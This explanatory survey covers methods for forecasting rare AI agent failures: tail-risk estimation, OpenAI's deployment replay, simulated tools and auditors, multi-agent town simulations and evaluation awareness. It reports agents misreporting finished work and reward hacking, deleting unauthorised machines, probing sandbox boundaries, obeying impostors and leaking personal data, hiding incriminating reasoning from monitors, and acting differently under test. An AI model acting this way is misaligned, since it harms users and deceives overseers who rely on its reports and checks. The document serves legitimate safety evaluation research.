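Some failures are hard to find even though their probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a fixed-length code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is computationally infeasible, but the probability of each code is easy to work out because the codes behave as if random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural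 Networks* argues for methods that don't depend on finding the inputs that cause failures, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the center, tested this idea on three small language models. They asked how often random text would lead a model to choose a particular next word or word fragment. They picked targets whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

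Their main internals-based method records the numbers inside the model just before it outputs a word. It splits each record into a part that bears on the target word and a remainder, treats the two as independent, and pairs every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. If a failure requires two unusual conditions at once, the method can combine them even if no single run contained both.

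Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the target, was more accurate than the internals-based method, and both beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers before scoring them, which a tester facing an unknown rate can't do. When Parulekar and Liu (2026) skipped the adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while the internals-based method overestimated them. They developed another internals-based method that was usually more accurate, but the earlier one did better when underestimates were heavily penalised. A company that would rather delay a release than make an unapproved payment might reasonably choose the method that overestimates.

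In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the center's researchers estimated a network's average output without any sampling. They report that this beat random sampling, but only for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### From words to actions

The failures Wu and Hilton studied were single words or fragments, whereas an agent's failures unfold over many steps. Researchers have since begun to estimate the chance that a whole response goes wrong. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model by shifting its internal activity, samples from them, and reweights the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. The estimates match those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to measure rates near one in 10,000.

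*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes mixing a model with an unsafe one and extrapolating back to the original. This method, too, can miss some failures. A reader gave the example of a model that occasionally calls the user a "numbskull" or a "buffoon". If the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more common, the extrapolation misses "buffoon".

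Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, while penalising large departures from the original model. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for the adjustment. Those events were particular words or fragments appearing in text from small models. The researchers want to forecast failures such as agents deleting databases or making irreversible payments, but they didn't test any agents.

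The method could extend to agents in principle. If the original agent and the adjusted one run in the same simulator, the world's part of a trajectory's probability cancels, and the trajectory's weight is

$$\prod_t \frac{P_{\text{original}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{P_{\text{adjusted}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

But small differences multiply over many steps, as Yang and colleagues warn. If the ratio at each step is 1.1, a trajectory's weight after 50 steps is about 117, and a few such trajectories can dominate the estimate. The company also needs to know the probability of each action, which it may not know if it rents the model from a developer.

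*SCARCE* (2026) moves closer to real use by estimating the chance of a violation per turn of conversation when a small share of users are hostile. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely stages. If six stages each have a 10% chance, given the one before, the chance of all six is one in a million, and a tester can measure each 10% chance with relatively few trials. For the invoice agent, the stages might be accepting a false claim, skipping the check for approval and calling the payment tool. *SCARCE* learns its stages from data, so an expert doesn't have to define them.

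### When the unseen failures are different

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined where the Jones forecast goes wrong. The forecast needs the line to stay straight beyond the test and the test to include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. They used it to forecast the chance that a model's reply to toxic prompts from real users would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Random noise usually pushes these forecasts up, so it is unlikely to explain why all eleven were too low.

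If a model's behaviour on common inputs contains no information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its failures become easier to forecast. For an agent that had to cross a simple grid while avoiding rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did about as well. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, their training reduced the error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training that only reduced the risk. In both cases the rare dangers had to be present in the training data.

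Failures without near misses are even harder to forecast. Suppose the invoice agent pays any invoice that contains a certain phrase but otherwise follows the rule perfectly. Its elicitation probabilities on all other invoices could look exactly like those of a safe agent, so extrapolating from them would not reveal the failure. Wu and Hilton discuss a more worrying version, in which a model checks for signs that it is in real use and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating the chance of catastrophe over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input at least some small probability. Their experiments, which used random strings of words and characters, fell far short of this breadth.

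Extrapolation is more credible for failures that develop gradually, such as giving in to an increasingly insistent supplier. The company can check this on its own data by using 300 of its 3,000 tests to forecast the worst result among the rest. If the forecast is far off, the extrapolation fails even over a tenfold increase in the number of tests. Even an accurate forecast would not cover kinds of invoice missing from the tests.

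## How well does replaying past conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

Testers who invent their own cases will miss some kinds. They miss fewer if they test a new agent on work an earlier agent has already done. The invoice company could take last year's emails, delete what the old agent did with each one, and record what the new agent does instead. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations and calls it deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues explain the method and compare its forecasts with what happened after release.

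### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
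4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old and new, and freeze them.
5. Have a grader model apply the instructions to every reply. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues forecast how often model *X* will show misbehaviour *c* in real use by having it answer conversations taken from model *Y*. Their forecast is $r_c(X \to Y)$, the share of *X*'s replies to those conversations that show *c*, and $r_c(X)$ is the share once *X* is in real use.

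The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven of which cover harmful content, such as harassment and extremist propaganda. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, and an invoice agent would be excluded for all three reasons.

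The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the replay software and registered final forecasts on 20 April 2026, more than a month after the release. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### Right about direction, less clearly right about rates

OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, tests a new model on real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared it with replay on the nine harmful-content categories it covers, over three releases, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the older method in seven (54%).

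Three of the older method's six misses were in the extremism category, where it showed no change each time because none of the models gave an extremist reply to the challenging prompts. Without that category, replay scores nine out of ten and the older method scores seven.

Nobody knows before a release which 13 rates will change a lot, so a developer needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the paper's data, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of those 12. This record is useful, but 12 cases is a small sample.

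Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Over all 60 forecasts (20 categories, three releases), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay, and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

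That assumption was the hardest competitor for replay to beat. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast for making the actual outcome improbable. If *K* of *N* real replies show the misbehaviour and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test gave no support to the claim that replay is more accurate overall (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on the commonest kinds of misbehaviour. Replay did very well on lying about tools, with a forecast of 198 per 100,000 when the old rate was 65 and the new one turned out to be 207. It did badly on fabricated facts, with a forecast of 127 when the old rate was 268 and the new one 322. Without fabricated facts, replay would have come out ahead.

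The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made their own method look worse. They had entered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, and a calculation error had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Replay still beat Challenging Prompts on rates after the correction, but only just (p = 0.047), and the researchers say this result no longer counts as confirmatory.

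Replay is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. It predicted the new model's rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The eight out of 11 slightly overstates replay's advantage, because a forecast of no change will do badly wherever the change is large. A cautious developer might use the old rate by default and depart from it only when replay shows a large difference.

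### The largest miss

That policy would have failed for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing the intended work. GPT-5.2 did it in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was a fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate.

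To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time, now on conversations from its own deployment. This splits the error of each forecast into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}$$

In the first factor, the model and the replay software are the same, and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the replay environment or from chance. The two factors can cancel, so a forecast looks perfect if changed traffic halves it and the replay environment doubles it.

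The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment alone must therefore have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product's, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, this is good news, because engineers can fix errors of this kind, unlike those caused by users changing what they ask.

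A developer can check the environment before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with what that model actually did. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6. The safety report published with that model, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. The same check had also shown a problem one release earlier, when *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases.

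The forum announcement of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that safety tests should be forecasts "with post-release scorecards". OpenAI could not fairly score the GPT-5.5 forecasts this way. By the time GPT-5.6 was ready, it had changed the replay software so much that it could no longer compare the forecasts with the real rates.

Rates are hard to predict partly because they change while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues compared rates from week to week within each deployment. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI had updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in what users asked can't account for all of the variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover more situations, but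 they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. For an invoice company, last month's emails may be a better guide than last year's, except perhaps just before the financial year ends.

### Misbehaviour that nobody has listed

Researchers can't forecast a kind of misbehaviour until someone has noticed that it exists. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations during the period studied. Their audit found it when they ran it in hindsight on conversations replayed with GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but OpenAI notes that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the whole study, which made it the easiest to find.

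For GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. The researchers take this to rule out any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds, the total risk of missing one would be 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more, and a single success with a common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

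OpenAI tested whether the monitor it uses on coding agents could detect a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mostly look at cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, researchers removed a known kind from the monitor's instructions. According to OpenAI, the monitor still gave 95% of the cases it had previously rated 3 a rating of at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3, so most would not have reached a reviewer.

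### Replaying an agent that uses tools

A chatbot's reply is only text, so a developer can generate a new one without consequences. An agent's reply can include hundreds of tool calls, and the logs contain no results for calls that the old agent never made. If a new invoice agent uses the live payment tool to get those results, it pays a supplier who was already paid last year.

Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The tool simulator can draw on four sources:

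- The original run. If the new agent makes a call that the old one made, it gets the same result, including any failure. This is important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. It helps less once the new agent has taken a different path.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, where the simulator can really run any command that needs no outside connection.
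- A database of past tool calls and their results, which shows what a typical response looks like.
- Access to network services that allows it to read but not to change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs that began identically, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these sources, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Poor judging doesn't explain that result, because GPT-5.4 had picked the real run 88% of the time when the simulator had none of the sources.

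Still, the test shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference. GPT-5.4 also powered the simulator, so as the judge it may overlook mistakes it would make itself. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator against successive versions of the judge. When OpenAI later repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time.

A forecaster needs the right rate of misbehaviour, which a realistic-looking run doesn't guarantee. OpenAI reports that when it replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error. Replay has also produced one encouraging forecast of a new agent's behaviour. It suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object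 to. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, the company's monitoring found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

The next model's replay gave a more favourable forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour going undetected. But Astra was also better at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's other tests, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

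### What outsiders can do without private records

Only the developer has its users' conversations. To test how well outsiders could predict a model's behaviour without them, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection was made in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free use of older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

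Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and without it some kinds of behaviour are hard to identify, such as concealing uncertainty. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a larger version of this experiment with five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is far too imprecise for the invoice company, but enough to distinguish a misbehaviour that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000. Messages from WildChat also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the people who wrote them had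 never used GPT-5.1.

The forecasts were much worse in the six categories closest to the work of agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they give for all dishonesty and similar behaviour, so the size of the gap is unclear. Some gap is easy to believe, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

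They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to judge which replies were misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking based on Anthropic's invented test scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether everyday chats reveal something about serious misbehaviour or whether both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also concede that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

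### What old conversations leave out

Each replay covers one turn by the model, however many tool calls that turn contains. The old model wrote the agent's earlier turns, and no user replies to the new one. If the old invoice agent asked for approval before that turn, the replay can't show whether the new agent would have forgotten to ask. If the new agent agrees to an early payment, the replay ends before the supplier can ask for a larger one. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but those experiments may be weak evidence about an agent that negotiates for a week.

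OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average, and none about 37% of the time. Most companies could measure only more common failures, because they have fewer records and replaying the same ones again adds little. Williams and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could extend the method to rarer failures.

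Every rate also depends on the grader. The same grader labels replies before and after release, so a close match between forecast and outcome shows only that replay predicts what the grader will flag. The grader may miss lies or flag honest replies as lies. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from old conversations causes the grader to flag facts as fabricated when they aren't, and that this may affect one model more than another. For the invoice rule, a company could avoid most of these problems by checking its payment records instead of using a model to grade replies.

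The hardest limit to remove is that users ask for what they believe a model can do, so old conversations reflect the old model's abilities rather than the new one's. Williams and colleagues found that traffic changed little enough between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for the forecasts to remain useful, but they warn against assuming the same after a sudden jump in ability. If the new invoice agent can change a supplier's bank details and the old one couldn't, fraudsters will soon learn to ask for it, and last year's emails will contain few such requests.

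## What can invented scenarios and simulated worlds show?

If last year's emails contain few requests to change a supplier's bank details, the invoice company has to make some up. It also has to invent the response to whatever the agent does next, such as questioning the supplier, looking up the old account or writing to a manager. Testers now leave most of this work to language models. One model plays the supplier, another makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, and a third grades the finished trajectory.

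Using a model to simulate an agent's tools goes back to ToolEmu (2023). *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a quick way to find dangerous uses of tools and failures caused by vague instructions. However, simulated tools are less realistic. A simulated payment tool may accept an account number that the real one would reject, and there is no real database to inspect afterwards. The paper contrasts this approach with OpenAgentSafety, a set of more than 350 tasks in which agents use a real browser, file system and messaging inside isolated containers. A program can then check the state of the environment after the agent has acted, while a grading model looks for unsafe attempts that failed.

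Simulating the user matters as much as simulating the tools. HAICosystem, which uses models to simulate both, found that single-message tests can greatly underestimate risk, because persuasion and bad intent may emerge only over several exchanges. A fraudster might send three helpful emails before mentioning a new bank account.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates this kind of test. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to see whether the agent will change bank details for a supplier in a hurry, and an auditor model runs the test. According to a summary of *Petri*, the auditor can rewrite the agent's standing instructions, invent tools, send messages, and roll a conversation back to try another approach. Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with misuse, and whistleblowing. Anthropic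 says that testing a hunch about a new model takes only minutes of hands-on work.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour at a time, whereas Petri explores widely. The researcher chooses a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios around it and reports how often and how severely it appears. Fresh scenarios are useful because, as Anthropic points out, fixed tests can leak into the training data of later models, or the models can outgrow them.

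Anthropic checked Bloom's grading against human labels. According to the website Rubinlake, people labelled 40 transcripts, which 11 models then graded. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, as Joshua Berkowitz reports. Choosing the best of 11 graders on only 40 transcripts slightly inflates this figure. Rank correlation also measures only whether the grader and people put the transcripts in the same order. A grader that scored every transcript two points above the human score would still have a correlation of 1, so the result supports comparisons between models better than any particular rate.

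In another check, researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, and Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion. People who read those transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so there may have been no difference for Bloom to detect.

These checks test how well Bloom recognises a behaviour in its own scenarios, not how often the behaviour occurs in real use. If *Q(s)* is the share of generated scenarios of type *s*, Bloom estimates $\sum_s Q(s)\,p(s)$, while the invoice company wants $\sum_s D(s)\,p(s)$. Suppose the agent changes the bank details in eight of 100 invented scams. If one real email in 1,000 is a scam of this kind, the agent will make the mistake in eight of every 100,000 emails. If one in 50 is, it will make the mistake in 160. Importance sampling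 could correct for the difference if the company knew *D(s)*, but it is inventing scenarios because it has no records of real ones.

### Searching until something goes wrong

An auditor that can adapt its scenarios and roll back conversations is a search program, and its results should be read as the results of a search. OpenAI's auditors also adapt their scenarios. They found the borrowed credentials, removed checks and fabricated records already described, as well as a model trying to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to recover lost data.

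OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each of these took, and without that number we can infer almost nothing about how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose the invoice agent falls for a certain trick once in 500 tries. An auditor that makes 1,500 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the auditor reports only that it succeeded, readers can't distinguish this agent from one that falls for the trick half the time.

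The company can keep the successful scenario fixed and run it another 500 times to get a fair estimate of *p(s)*. OpenAI does something similar when a discovery exposes a gap in its fixed tests, validating the finding and building a new test from it. The company still doesn't know *D(s)*, since perhaps no supplier will ever write the email that the auditor wrote. The scenario itself may also be faulty. If the simulated approval system never answers and the agent eventually gives up on it, the test shows little about how the agent would treat a working system.

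Some decisions require only knowing that a failure is possible. If a company learns that its agent can change bank details without checking them, it can remove the agent's permission to change them, however rare the mistake. OpenAI also uses such failures to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

### Comparing invented tests with real use

In at least one study, OpenAI directly compared whether models respect warnings in tests and in production. Models that reasoned a lot about how someone would grade them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. This surprised OpenAI, since one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production. OpenAI gives no figures, but the pattern resembles the results from replayed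 conversations, where direction was easier to predict than rate.

Sheahan and Carroll got closely matching rankings from everyday chats and invented scenarios, although neither ranking used records of what the models did after release. A company choosing between two invoice agents can give some weight to invented tests, but it has much less reason to believe the percentages from those tests.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

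Most invented scenarios last minutes or hours and involve one agent. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had persistent memories, live news and more than 120 tools. They needed credits to restore their energy and died if it ran out. They could pass laws by a 70% vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three.

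All ten Claude agents survived and committed no crimes. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the ten Gemini agents also survived, but committed 683 crimes. Verdict reports that the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed very few crimes, but they never voted and also died out. Judged by crime count alone, their town would have looked almost as successful as Claude's. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

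The setting encouraged misbehaviour. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and their instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do it, followed by a statement that violence was criminal. The agent playing the conflict mediator had orders to use physical confrontations, and another had orders to take what it could. All the models received the same instructions, so the differences between them are still informative, but the number of crimes is weak evidence of how often an office agent would steal.

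The towns ranked differently on honesty. The Claude town had the most confirmed deception, with 18 messages in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when its account showed that it had some. There were seven such messages in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. One lie sent to five neighbours counts as five messages, so the Claude total reflects only a handful of episodes.

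Akkil and colleagues could check these claims because the simulation kept a ledger. The grading model had flagged 81 messages as deceptive across the five towns. The records confirmed 39 of these, 11 belonged to experiments that the agents had openly declared, 14 were false alarms, and 17 could not be verified. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft or arson that the model had classified as invented. Bloom's rank correlation could not have shown how many flags were wrong, and a simulated tool without a ledger would have provided no records to check them against.

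### Good behaviour in bad company

The result that drew most attention came from the mixed town, where the two Claude agents broke the rules three times in 8,168 actions. Claude agents broke no rules in the all-Claude town. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it.

The evidence for drift in the Claude agents is thin. One agent, Kade, committed all three violations. A Gemini agent had twice burned down Kade's home, and on the tenth day Kade threatened that agent and then stole from it twice. Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, but even at its mixed-town rate of three in 4,122 actions, it would have had about a one in four chance of committing none there. If the three acts count as one episode, as they probably should, the chance is nearly two in three. These results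 don't show that Kade had absorbed its neighbours' norms, because it may always have been willing to retaliate and never had cause to among other Claude agents.

The Grok agents changed much more, breaking the rules in 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues credit a law-abiding majority, though elsewhere they describe the same town as having a high-violation majority. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. Roles may also explain the change. In the all-Grok town, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose instructions included destabilising rivals, were both in the first day's fighting. In the mixed town, Gemini played both roles. Roles can't explain everything, since Grok broke the rules in 3.6% of actions when playing Kade, while Claude did so in 0.07% in the same role. Separating the two influences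 would require swapping the models between roles and running the town again.

The researchers ran each town several times and say the broad pattern held, but they report figures from only one run of each. They also used cheaper models to keep costs down. Emergence, the company behind the study, sells agent systems to businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards within models would keep such systems predictable, and called for a separate layer based on formal verification. Five towns can't support such a general claim, and Emergence has a commercial interest in it because it sells the software around models. The company has, however, released the prompts and logs. Belinda Chiera, who helps run an industrial AI research centre at Adelaide University, told Live Science that the project was a way to stress-test possibilities rather than a direct forecast.

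Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the first week of a run may be enough to predict the rest, because the towns' crime rates had separated by then. That would help a company that could watch a new agent for a week before trusting it. But someone watching for only a week would have missed both surprises about Claude, because the grader flagged nothing in the all-Claude town until the tenth date in the log, and Kade's thefts came on the tenth day.

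### Two weeks with real accounts

Shapira and colleagues tested six agents with real software and real people. The agents had their own email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. The situations were still partly invented, with planted secrets and a fictional owner.

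The researchers describe eleven failures. Agents obeyed strangers, and one gave a list of 124 emails to someone who wasn't its owner. An agent disclosed a Social Security number and bank details. Another accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request. Agents started background processes with no set end, then reported that the job was done. One wiped its owner's email setup to protect a stranger's secret, then claimed the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. A grader that read only the agent's report would have missed that failure.

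Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents resisted, for instance by refusing to forge an email's sender or alter stored records. The eleven failures and five successes can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers set out to show that such failures exist and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. Several people tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attacks are weak evidence that an agent is secure. The agents ran on early, buggy software with very broad permissions, and better engineering should prevent some of these failures. The researchers doubt that it can prevent all of them, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell who has authority.

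### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Some of the failures required two agents. When a researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, they kept replying for at least nine days. One agent read its own posts in a shared channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began publishing its source code to compare. Without being asked, another agent passed on a rules document that an outsider had tampered with.

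Contact between agents can also make them safer. One agent refused a suspicious request that another had granted and warned the other about it, and the two agreed to be more careful. In another case, two agents rightly dismissed a claim that an impostor controlled their owner's account, but both had checked by asking that same account. Their agreement therefore added almost no evidence, much as having a second copy of a model review payments adds little.

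The formula for a trajectory shows what separate tests leave out. Suppose agents *A* and *B* take turns and, for simplicity, both see everything that has happened. If *B*'s action at step *t* is $b_t$, then

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \prod_t P_A(a_t \mid h_t)\,P_B(b_t \mid h_t, a_t)\,P_{\text{world}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, b_t).$$

A test of *A* alone replaces $P_B$ with a script or a simulated user, so it measures what *A* does after the histories that the stand-in tends to produce. Someone who knew how each agent would act after every possible history could predict how the pair would behave, but testers see only a sample of histories, and the ones that matter may arise only when the two agents interact. No Claude agent ever burned anything down, so no test of Kade among Claude agents could have included the situation in which Kade stole.

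Testing every combination isn't practical either. Four models can fill ten roles in more than a million ways (4¹⁰), and Emergence reported on five of those combinations. The invoice company is better placed because it can test its agent together with its own reviewing agent, using the exact models and harnesses it will deploy. It can't do that with its suppliers' agents, which it doesn't control, but it can have several models stand in for them, some acting honestly and some not, and see how much the results vary. If the invoice agent pays correctly with one stand-in and wrongly with another, its error rate will depend on which agents its suppliers use.

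## What happens when the agent recognises that it is being tested?

Every test described so far assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would at work. But the invoice agent may notice signs that it is being tested. The invented supplier has no website, the dummy payment tool confirms transfers faster than any bank does, and the one invoice without an approval comes with a pushy email. If the agent concludes that no real money is moving, or that someone is grading it, it may handle the invoice differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an agent's recognition that it is being tested.

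The term "evaluation awareness" covers telling a test from real use, writing in the reasoning that this looks like a test, and acting differently because of it. An agent can recognise tests without acting differently, or act differently without ever writing that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it varied partly independently, so a single score for evaluation awareness can mislead.

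### Noticing, saying and acting

The simplest way to measure this ability is to show a model some transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Frontier models do better than chance, although the best model in one study that *Xeno-Interpretability* cites still fell short of a simple human baseline. A model that can identify tests when asked may not do so while working, so researchers also train probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested probes on six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe for each model ranked the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they use it.

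Researchers disagree about where the ability comes from, but neither of the two explanations below suggests that the problem will go away. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, attributes the ability more to instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) than to model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites earlier work in which awareness grew with size.

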